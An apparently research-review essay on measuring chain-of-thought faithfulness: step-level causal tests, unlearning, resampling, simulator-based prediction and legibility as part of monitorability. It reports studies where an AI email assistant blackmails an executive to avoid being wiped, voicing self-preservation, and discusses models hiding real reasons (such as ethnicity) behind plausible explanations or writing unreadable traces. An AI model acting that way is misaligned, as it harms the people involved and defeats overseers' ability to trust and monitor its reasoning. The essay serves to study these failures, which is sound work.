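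Even with this allowance for repetition, many steps score close to zero. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report that on MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps scored 0.005 or less for Qwen3.6-35B, and about a third did for Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters. They call such steps decorative. Most were calculations, but some were self-checks. High scores were rare. When a small model in the R1 family worked on problems from the AIME competition, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

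These shares probably overstate how much of a trace is decorative. The score relies on forced answering, so a step that matters only because of what the model writes next will score low. Early in a long solution, the model's confidence in its eventual answer may be close to zero whether or not a step is correct, and both differences will then be close to zero too. This might help explain why later steps scored higher on average.

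The alterations can also be too small to change the answer. In the 66666 problem, the answer depends on the decimal value 419,430, but adding or subtracting 3 leaves it between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. The number would still need 19 bits, so the step could score close to zero even if the model relied on it completely.

The pruning experiment is better evidence that many low-scoring steps are dispensable. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in traces from Nemotron3-Super-120B, removed some of them and asked the model to answer from the rest. Removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is a stronger test than altering one step at a time, because steps that can substitute for each other would be removed together. It shows that the model can reach its answer from the shortened text, but the deleted steps may still have helped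 produce the text that was left.

They also computed the average difference in the models' internal activity between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, and added it to a model's activity on a corrupted step that the model had been ignoring. For one small R1-family model on AMC competition problems, this turned a right answer into a wrong one in 55.0% of cases at the most effective layer, compared with 4.0% for a random change of the same size. The effect was much weaker in another model, at 17.6% compared with 3.5%. The score therefore seems to track something about whether a model uses a step. The cutoff of 0.005 looks somewhat arbitrary, though, because steps scoring below 0.03 were hard to distinguish from those scoring zero in the same experiments.

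### Erasing a step from the model

Each test so far changes the text the model reads but not the information stored in the model. If a trace states that Paris is the capital of France, deleting that sentence won't stop the model from answering Paris. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests therefore measure only contextual faithfulness, or whether the answer agrees with the written reasoning. They want to measure parametric faithfulness, or whether the reasoning matches what the model has stored in its parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

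Their method splits an ordinary trace into sentences. For each sentence, they retrain a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, changing only a part of the network that researchers associate with stored facts. They then ask the original and the retrained model for the answer without letting either write a trace. If the answers differ, the original model was using something in that sentence.

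Retraining could also damage the model in general, so Tutek and colleagues check its answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset and its MMLU score. For Llama-3-8B, erasing a sentence reduced that sentence's probability by 21% to 48%, depending on the dataset. At least 95.7% of the answers to the other questions stayed the same, and the MMLU score hardly changed.

Unlearning single steps often changed the answer. Tutek and colleagues treat the rate of such changes as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer could mean that the erasure failed, that the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or that the trace was unfaithful. Redundancy is a problem here too, but the backup is in the network instead of the text. In a separate study, human readers generally didn't find the steps that mattered most to be plausible explanations, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's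 warning against judging faithfulness by how convincing a text seems.

The method is hard to apply to the reasoning models that prompted the debate. The experiments used four small instruction-following models on multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without writing a trace. A reasoning model may need thousands of tokens to solve a difficult competition problem. If it can't solve the problem without a trace, comparing the answers it gives without one reveals little about its normal reasoning.

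### Steps near the end of the trace

A model may keep writing after it has settled on an answer. Bogdan and colleagues therefore leave out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of the resampled continuations give the same answer.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to locate the point after which steps stop mattering. They corrupt a step, delete everything after it and measure how much of the model's confidence disappears. Confidence here means the lead of the correct answer's first token over its strongest rival, adjusted so that different models are comparable. The score is

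100 × (L_clean − L_corrupt) / |L_clean|,

where L is that lead with the full, correct trace or with the corrupted and shortened one. A score of 50 means that half the lead has gone. The "reasoning horizon" is the step at which corruption does the most damage on average, leaving out the first step.

Ye and colleagues place this horizon at 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and conclude that the remaining steps contribute little or even do harm. Their table gives weaker support for a common turning point. Only three of its nine horizons, which cover three models on three tasks, fall within that range, all at 75%. The others run from 63% to 100%. For two models on a 16-step logic task, the horizon is step 16, so no later steps remain in which influence could decline.

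The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the traces had 8 to 16 steps, so the percentage may not carry over to a trace of 144 sentences. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score late in the trace is ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the corrupted step or already had enough information from earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues, who used longer traces and altered them differently, found more influential steps toward the end.

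In one of the nine results, Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of the logic questions correctly but had an average score of −52.5, meaning that corrupting the trace made it more confident in the correct answer. The trace seems to have interfered with an answer that the model could reach without it.

### Text the model would not have written

A corrupted step may be a sentence that the model would never have written at that point. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step because it didn't need it or because the sentence was out of place. Reasoning models are also good at backtracking, so a model might correct the inserted mistake and arrive at its original answer. The test would then count the step as irrelevant even though the model had responded to it.

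*Thought Branches* compares sentences inserted into a model's reasoning trace with ones the model produces itself. In the main scenario, an AI email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to have it wiped. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different traces. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and chose those with the intended meaning.

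The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on how often the model used blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A researcher who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that doubt and ethical reflection in the trace hardly matter.

The immediate reactions differed less clearly. The model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones, but it changed its plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). The resampled sentences may also have worked better partly because they were more specific. One handwritten example is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responds to the claim just before it.

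The pattern didn't hold in mathematics, where the model ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the resampled ones. *Thought Branches* suggests that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, so a model can act on one inserted from outside. This is somewhat reassuring for measures such as the True-Thinking Score, which alter numbers in mathematical traces, but less so for applying the same edits to a trace about what an assistant should do.

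With resampling, a deleted idea can come back. If the model drops a sentence about the executive's affair and makes the same point three sentences later, the outcome will look unaffected even if the idea was essential. *Thought Branches* measures how many rounds of resampling it takes to get rid of an idea and calls this number the idea's resilience. It then calculates the idea's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears again. Forced answering avoids this problem because the model writes nothing after the step, but for the same reason it misses the value of plans.

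This correction changed the conclusions about blackmail. All types of sentence looked roughly equal in ordinary counterfactual importance, but once the researchers excluded returning ideas, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. The researchers take this as evidence that such statements don't drive the decision, though they note that their methods can't rule out a motive inside the model that the text doesn't capture.

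The high score for plans should be read with caution, because part of it comes from how the traces were selected. A trace that never again contains anything like a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the original sentence contributed. The low score for self-preservation is less open to this doubt, since the models blackmailed at nearly the same rate when that theme was absent from the rest of the trace.

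### Steps that are true but change nothing

Even with better edits, we would still have to decide whether a step must affect the answer to be faithful. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a model decided whether to interview job candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had very little effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Bogdan and colleagues likewise found that statements of the final answer had the lowest counterfactual importance of any sentence type. A reader would be right to believe these sentences, but they would count as unfaithful under a strict test of causal relevance.

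The same can happen with an explanation. Deleting the sentence about Paris changes nothing, but if the model used that fact, the sentence correctly explains why it gave the answer. The unlearning test could detect this, because erasing the fact from the model should change the answer. A model can use the information in a step without using the sentence that expresses it, so whether the step is causally relevant depends on which of the two the definition requires the model to use.

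Lanham and colleagues allowed that post-hoc reasoning could be faithful, but saw no strong reason to expect it to be, since the answer doesn't depend on what the model writes. It seems sensible to treat a low-scoring step the same way. Zhao and colleagues go further, warning that a large share of a trace may not be a trustworthy record of the computation. Their measurements show that many steps have little effect on the answer, but to show that those steps are false, they would have to compare the steps' content with the model's internal reasoning, which they don't do.

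A step that scores high on causal effect isn't necessarily honest, because a biased argument can change the answer without revealing the source of the bias. *Thought Branches* therefore distinguishes a sentence's causal effect from whether it explains what is happening inside the model.

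## Must the trace let a reader predict the model's other answers?

A reader can learn something true about how a model decides from a sentence that had no effect on its answer. If a model writes that it rejected a candidate for lack of experience, a reader can expect it to accept a similar candidate with more experience, whether or not the sentence influenced the rejection. The third definition, counterfactual simulatability, relies on such predictions. Researchers use the term "simulator" for the person or other language model that reads the trace and makes the predictions.

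### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models' free-form explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say yes about pork belly too. It said no, so its explanation, though sensible, would mislead a reader about its other answer.

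In their test, a language model reads the explanation and writes related questions, ten per explanation for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. A reader then judges whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, and questions for which it implies nothing drop out. For the set C* of questions that remain,

precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in C*.

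h(x′) is the answer the reader infers for an altered question x′, and o(x′) is the answer the model gives. The bracket equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If the reader can infer answers to six of the ten questions and the model agrees on five of those six, precision is 5/6, or about 83%. Generality is higher for explanations that apply to more varied questions, so an explanation about all humans and meat would score higher than one about Muslims and pork.

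On StrategyQA, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found an explanation (0.012), which again supports Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

A precision of about 80% is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers would have done without the explanation. A reader who guessed would get half of the yes/no questions right, and one who assumed that GPT-4 knows the facts would do better.

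### The gain from reading the explanation

Later researchers therefore ask for two predictions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, along with its trace or explanation.
2. Show the simulator the question, the answer and an altered question, and ask how the model will answer the altered one.
3. Ask the simulator again, this time with the trace or explanation as well.
4. Put the altered question to the model and check both predictions.

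If A₀ is the simulator's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

gain = A₁ − A₀,

normalized gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose the simulator's accuracy rises from 60% to 72%. It gained 12 of a possible 40 points, so the normalized gain is 12/40, or 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% would also give 30%. A negative value means the explanation misled the simulator.

The 66666 problem shows why the altered questions must be chosen carefully. Suppose the altered question asks about 16666, which has 17 bits because its first digit needs only one bit. A reader of the trace will expect the model to convert the number and answer 17. But any simulator that can do the arithmetic will predict 17 without the trace, so the trace doesn't improve the prediction. The method needs questions that the model answers differently from how the simulator would answer them itself.

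In the invented variant, the trace mentions the professor's note only as a second opinion. If the altered question leaves out the note, a simulator that trusts the trace will still predict 20, but the model answers 19. A simulator without the trace might have suspected that the note influenced the original answer and correctly predicted 19, in which case the gain from the trace on this question is negative.

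### Decisions about patients and employees

The largest positive result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), who introduced the normalized version of the gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted a measure that would remain useful longer than the hint test. Planted hints change recent models' answers less and less often, which leaves researchers few changed answers to study, although some hints still change the answers of open models fairly often.

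The study turned seven public datasets into two-way decisions. For example, a model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease, or reads about an employee and predicts whether they will soon leave the company. The altered question describes another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Moral dilemmas, one of the seven datasets, needed a different procedure. The study covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, and uses five language models as simulators.

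Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with average gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalized gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which closed about 35% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues measured a normalized gain of 35.6%, and they estimate that even a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach only 77.8%.

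These results are for explanations addressed to the user, not for reasoning traces. The order of answer and explanation was random, so some explanations came before the answer. But when a model also wrote a trace, the simulators in the main experiment didn't see it.

Some individual failures are worse than the averages suggest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The men die in both versions, but the explanation never mentions gender.

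Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators are wrong after reading it. In one breakdown of ten models, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these cases may just be hard to predict, since the definition doesn't require any simulator to be right without the explanation.

A further experiment makes the positive result harder to interpret. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Across families, the normalized gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes, so the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the remaining difference, which favored the models' own explanations in every family, as evidence that models have information about their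 own decisions that other models lack.

That may be right, but the remainder is small, and most of the gain doesn't depend on any such knowledge. Different models may weigh a patient's features in much the same way, so that one model's explanation is also true of another. Or almost any sensible explanation may make simulators less likely to predict a change that doesn't happen. Without an explanation, they too often expected the altered question to change the answer. For gpt-oss-20b, they did so in 35.4% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and reading the explanation cut the figure to 18.2%.

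### The same test on reasoning traces

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the test to reasoning traces, mainly those of gpt-oss-120b. For each question they compute two scores:

F_trace = 1[g(x, r, y, x′) = y′],

F_answer = 1[g(x, y, x′) = y′],

where x is the original question, r the trace, y the answer, x′ the altered question and y′ the model's answer to it. The function g is the simulator's prediction. The difference F_trace − F_answer is 1 if the trace corrected a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all the questions is the gain.

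Hase and Potts altered questions in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about different entities. They kept only the questions where the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by answering for itself. This should have left plenty of room for the trace to help, but before any training it added only about 1.5 points each on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and a set of questions about justice.

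For the other kind, they planted a cue in the original question and removed it in the altered one, much as in a hint test. The simulator had to tell whether the answer would change. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because if cues rarely matter, a simulator can score well by always predicting no change. Hase and Potts therefore use

√(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. On SNLI, a simulator with the untrained model's trace caught only 12% of the influenced answers. Even if it had raised false alarms on just 3% of the others, its score would have been √(0.12 × 0.97), or about 34%. Training the model to write traces that helped the simulator raised this score by about 35 points, but raised accuracy on the generic questions by only 2.

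The 1.5 points can't be compared directly with Mayne and colleagues' results because the questions and simulators differ. Still, a reader who knew only the headline finding that self-explanations help would probably have expected more from a trace.

### Explaining odd behavior

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported in *Would This Change Your Answer?* a case in which explanations didn't help at all. They collected unexpected behaviors from a model's responses to prompts, most of them real user conversations, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to look for the cause.

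In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It stated the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma seems to have relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

Each investigation yields claims that a particular edit would change the behavior. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are fairly plausible because they come from hypotheses the agent chose to test. A simulator reads the whole exchange, with or without the model's explanation of its behavior, and estimates whether a claim is true.

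Karvonen and colleagues tried five simulators, from the small open model Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from the two untrained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, did not improve the simulators' predictions. The models ran with their reasoning mode off and wrote these explanations in reply to a follow-up question, so they had no trace to draw on.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the conflict with Mayne and colleagues. It seems plausible to me that this explains most of it.

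A patient description lists a handful of features and the altered question changes one or two of them, so an explanation that ranks the features is directly relevant to predicting the new answer. An odd behavior, however, could be caused by anything in a long prompt. Many of these behaviors are also mistakes, and a model that detected that parameter names were misleading it might not have made them.

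The baselines differ as well. When they withhold the explanation, Mayne and colleagues give simulators only a bare answer, whereas Karvonen and colleagues give them the model's full response, which may already contain its reasons and so leave less for an explanation to add. Neither study varies the task and the baseline separately, so how much each contributes to the difference in results is unknown. The strength of the simulators is a less likely cause, since even the weakest of the five predicted no better with the untrained models' explanations.

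### Strong and weak simulators

In other experiments, the simulator's strength matters a lot. The following figures from Mayne and colleagues are averages over the models they studied. The last column is calculated from the other two accuracies.

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
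| gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| gemini-3-flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest simulators gain about 5 points, less than half as much as the others. Normalizing is supposed to correct for their higher starting point, but a clear difference remains.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar pattern on StrategyQA. Explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Both gains are much larger than those Mayne and colleagues found, perhaps partly because these simulators could decline to guess when they thought the answer didn't follow, and an explanation may have made them more willing to guess. In a smaller study, people also predicted better with explanations.

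When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own odd behavior, the resulting explanations improved weak simulators' predictions but worsened those of strong simulators. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and a strong simulator could already predict better from the exchange alone.

A gain therefore depends on both the trace and the simulator, so a single figure means little unless readers know which simulator produced it. Comparisons between models depend less on the simulator. Mayne and colleagues' five simulators ranked the 18 models in broadly similar orders, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

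### Who picks the altered questions?

The choice of altered questions affects the score just as much. With Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain fell steadily as they allowed one, three and then five features to differ from the original case. That is reasonable, since an explanation of one decision needn't cover very different cases, but the definition doesn't specify how much the altered questions should differ from the original.

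Distant questions can also be a poor test of an explanation, because the answers may depend on information it didn't need to include. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the simulator has to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

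Hong and Roth compared several ways of altering a question, including swapping a key term for a related one, changing "all" to "some", and adding background facts. No method gave the largest gain in every case. Adding facts worked much less well with the stronger simulator, which already predicted 62.7% of those answers before seeing an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one.

A more serious weakness of Chen and colleagues' procedure is that it generates altered questions from the explanation itself and discards any that the explanation doesn't settle. If gender influenced a decision but the explanation never mentions gender, the procedure is unlikely to produce a question that changes only gender. Mayne and colleagues detected GPT-5.2's reversal because their questions didn't depend on what the explanation mentioned.

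### Good predictions without the real reason

A trace can help a reader predict a model's answers and still not show why the model gives them. For example, a model might refuse loans in certain districts because of the residents' ethnicity, while its traces cite the districts' default rates. If ethnicity and default rates are correlated, a reader who believes the traces will correctly predict many refusals. The reader would discover the problem only by asking a question that separates the two factors, such as one about a district with the same default rate but residents of a different ethnicity.

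Altered questions from real data are not ideal for detecting concealed reasons. They avoid absurd combinations, but they also preserve many of the correlations that can mask such reasons. Mayne and colleagues looked for signs of concealment when models predicted income from census data. Misleading explanations were no more common when sex, race or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation changed. This is evidence against a general tendency to conceal sensitive reasons, at least in tasks where concealment has little benefit for the model.

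The definition also accepts explanations that had no effect on the answer. In a summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues treat this as a merit. They distinguish explanatory faithfulness, whether the text describes the model's reasoning correctly, from causal faithfulness, whether the text helped produce the answer. They argue that as models improve, they will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and fewer explanations will be causal. A definition that required causal influence would then reject accurate explanations.

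The evidence so far somewhat supports separating the two. Chen and colleagues expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise than explanations written after it, but they found no clear difference. Hong and Roth didn't find one either. Both studies used ordinary models with short texts, so they don't settle the question for reasoning models.

The weakness of the argument is that an explanation that doesn't help cause the model's answers may stop matching its behavior without changing any of those answers. A good score on ordinary medical and business questions is then little evidence that the explanations will match the model's behavior when it has a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that how the two settings are related is an open question.

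### Reading thousands of tokens

Most of this evidence comes from texts far shorter than the 4,208-token average in Bogdan and colleagues' sample. The traces that Hase and Potts studied averaged 137 words on MMLU before training. Karvonen and colleagues reran their pipeline on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, but limited it to 1,024 tokens.

In that run, simulators that saw the trace as part of the exchange had a 0.87 chance of ranking a random true claim above a random false one, compared with 0.81 in the earlier runs without reasoning. The trace may have helped, but the claims were also different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

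In one of their examples, the model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason in its trace was the show's popularity. But when the researchers moved the show from first on the list to last, the model picked it only 4 times. A reader who believed the trace would have predicted no change.

In the other example, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as seeking peace in 29 of 30 responses, but 27 of the traces contained nothing about how it would portray him, so more reading wouldn't have helped here.

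Mayne and colleagues compare long and short texts most directly. For the Qwen 3 models, they gave simulators either the raw trace, which averaged 722 words, or the explanation addressed to the user, which averaged 135. Both improved the simulators' predictions, but the explanation consistently helped more. They suggest that the model names the important features when asked to explain, and that a simulator may struggle to find them in a text five times as long.

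The simulator's task probably gets harder as traces get longer, because it has to work out which of the candidate answers and dropped methods reflect how the model would treat a new case. A low gain could mean either that the trace lacks the information or that the simulator failed to find it. Trying a stronger simulator on the same trace would help distinguish the two.

Relying on people also becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human simulators on StrategyQA about as often as they agreed with each other, which partly justifies using models instead. But the explanations in that study were short, and a language model may find information in a very long trace that a person would miss.

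A good summary could well be as useful as the full trace for ordinary prediction, or more useful, given how Mayne and colleagues' shorter explanations performed. It would be less useful for unusual influences, since a summarizer might leave out a brief remark about a hint or a list position.

A high score for a summary also wouldn't show that the trace was informative. The summarizer is often a capable model, and it could help the simulator by adding a sensible explanation that the trace never contained. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, outsiders' explanations worked nearly as well as the model's own. One check is to have the same summarizer write a second explanation from the question and answer alone. If simulators predict no better with the summary than with that explanation, the trace didn't improve their predictions.

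## Must the trace be readable?

A simulator can only use a trace it can follow. The fourth definition, legibility, makes this a separate requirement. The other three definitions compare the trace with the model's behavior, but legibility compares it with what a reader can follow, so it is doubtful whether legibility belongs under faithfulness.

### Part of faithfulness, or separate from it?

The best argument for including readability in the definition is that only meaningful text can be true or false, so gibberish can't be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. But readers differ in what they can understand. If a model reasons in German about an English question, a reader who doesn't know German can't follow the trace, even though a translation might show that it's accurate.

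The more modest claim that a trace must be readable for its faithfulness to be tested holds for two of the other definitions. In a hint test, the judge has to recognize a mention of the hint, and a simulator has to understand the trace to benefit from it. The claim does not hold for causal relevance, because a researcher can delete a line of gibberish and see whether the answer changes.

Anthropic treats legibility and faithfulness as separate properties, and questions why English words should be able to convey every nuance of a decision made in a neural network. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) also separate the two. They set faithfulness aside because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to check a trace against it. Instead they measure legibility as one component of monitorability, which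 is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behavior from its trace. This seems the clearest approach, because it accounts for legibility without implying that a readable trace is faithful.

### Grading by a model

Emmons and colleagues have a language model score each trace from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

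One of their examples is finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A full derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace containing only a statement that the model must compute the square root of 25 scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips most of the derivation.

They graded only correct answers to hard questions. On easy questions the model may not need its trace, and wrong answers often come with confused text, so grading them would mix up legibility with ability. To check the grader, they damaged good traces. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, while deleting paragraphs lowered coverage but often left legibility intact.

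Emmons and colleagues tested five models, which scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. No trace scored below 2 for legibility. The grader mostly took points off for repetitive or convoluted text, not for strange language. The scores depended somewhat on the grader. Qwen3-235B's legibility fell from 97.3% to 93.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. With scores this close to the maximum, a developer can use them to detect that something has gone wrong with a new model, but can't learn much about which of two ordinary models is easier to read. Emmons and colleagues also warn that the scores may be too high for tasks outside benchmarks.

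Graders define readability differently. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a model chose which of two traces a person could follow more easily, but its criteria included having no incorrect intermediate results. Under Emmons and colleagues' rubric, a trace full of mistakes can still score 4 if the reader can follow them. This rubric suits long traces better, because a model that makes an error and records it clearly shouldn't lose legibility points.

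### Testing what readers can do

The alternative to grading is to give readers a task they can do only if they have understood the text. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) did this with 18 graduate students, who read reasoning from four language models, arranged in one of three formats. They answered multiple-choice questions, such as which main point most of the attempts relied on, and got 79% to 82% right, depending on the format. However, the displays were edited, and a raw trace might well be harder to understand.

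Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used weaker language models as readers. They showed a small model the beginning of a trace and let it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. Their main score is

transfer utility = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x),

where μ(x) is the small models' accuracy after the first x% of the trace and X is the set of cutting points. If accuracy is 40%, 60% and 95% at three points, the score is 65%. A trace that skips steps scores low because the small model can't fill the gaps.

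They applied this to 84,396 traces from 12 open models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came eleventh in transfer utility. Emmons and colleagues' grader had given the same model 99.7% for legibility. Both results can be right, because the traces may be clear to a capable grader and still leave out steps that a weak reader needs.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. The transfer utility ranking only partly supports this, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third.

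The score seems to capture something useful. When a small model judged whether mathematics traces were correct, it was more often right to call a trace wrong if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90 when the researchers had inserted the errors). On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length. They suggest that the small models didn't know enough science to check the reasoning, however fully a trace explained it.

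### Fluent but untrue

Suppose the note in the 66666 problem gives the right answer, 19, and the model copies it, then writes out a correct conversion to decimal without ever mentioning the note. A reader can follow every line and reach 19 without help, so the trace would probably score 4 for both legibility and coverage. But it would fail a hint test. Chen and colleagues' results show that this kind of failure happens in practice.

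Readers can also understand every sentence in a trace but misunderstand how the sentences are connected. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people which step of a trace influenced a later one, and checked their answers against experiments on the model. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where agreement was high, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

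Some of those errors may come from noise in the experiments that no reader could predict. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled a model's solutions 50 times from each step and counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. To estimate how well any reader could realistically do given the noise, they measured how well half of the data predicted the other half.

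In one geometry trace, two steps raise the possibility of an error. The one about the problem setup changed nothing, but the one about the coordinates of point A led the model to a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read such traces were poor at finding the consequential steps. Without training, the best judge reached only about a ninth of the realistic maximum on the main datasets. Training helped mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained judges reached about half of the maximum, compared with 10% to 20% on correct solutions.

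These figures are for a small model with its reasoning mode off. Consequential steps were also hard to find because they made up 1.8% of the total. Still, the judges could presumably understand the sentences, so being able to read a sentence seems to reveal little about its causal relevance.

### Unreadable but useful

The opposite failure is a trace that people can't read but the model uses. The best-known evidence for this has weakened. Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models sometimes write passages that appear to be nonsense. He also found that removing those passages considerably reduced performance, according to Sullivan and Koller in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026).

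In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment, which used 100 graduate-level science questions with three responses to each. Jose's requests had gone to Targon, one of several companies that host the open model, while the new run used Novita. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the share of traces scoring 5 or more fell from 34.9% to 0.5%, and none of the new traces looked like gibberish.

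The error rates also suggest that something was wrong with Targon's version of the model. Of its 60 least readable traces, 42 ended in a wrong answer. On the questions that had produced the worst text, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. Jose replied that the rerun was fairly convincing and that the paper didn't properly support some of its claims. He still thought the evidence that models make some use of illegible text was interesting. He added that an illegible passage can help a model more than writing nothing, even if readable reasoning would have helped more.

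The remaining evidence is scattered examples from stronger models. Sullivan and Koller reprint a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found during its tests. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a plain remark about the final code steps. They also cite a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues that found unreadable text in leading models' internal reasoning. These examples show that such text exists, but not how common it is or whether the model needed it.

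There is at least a good reason why training might produce it. If a model earns a reward only for a right answer y to a question x, its expected reward is the probability

π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) π(z | x),

with the sum taken over all possible traces z. A trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. If an unreadable trace leads to the right answer as often as a readable one, the model earns the same reward for either, and nothing in the reward holds it to ordinary language. Training on worked examples does, because it penalizes the model for departing from them.

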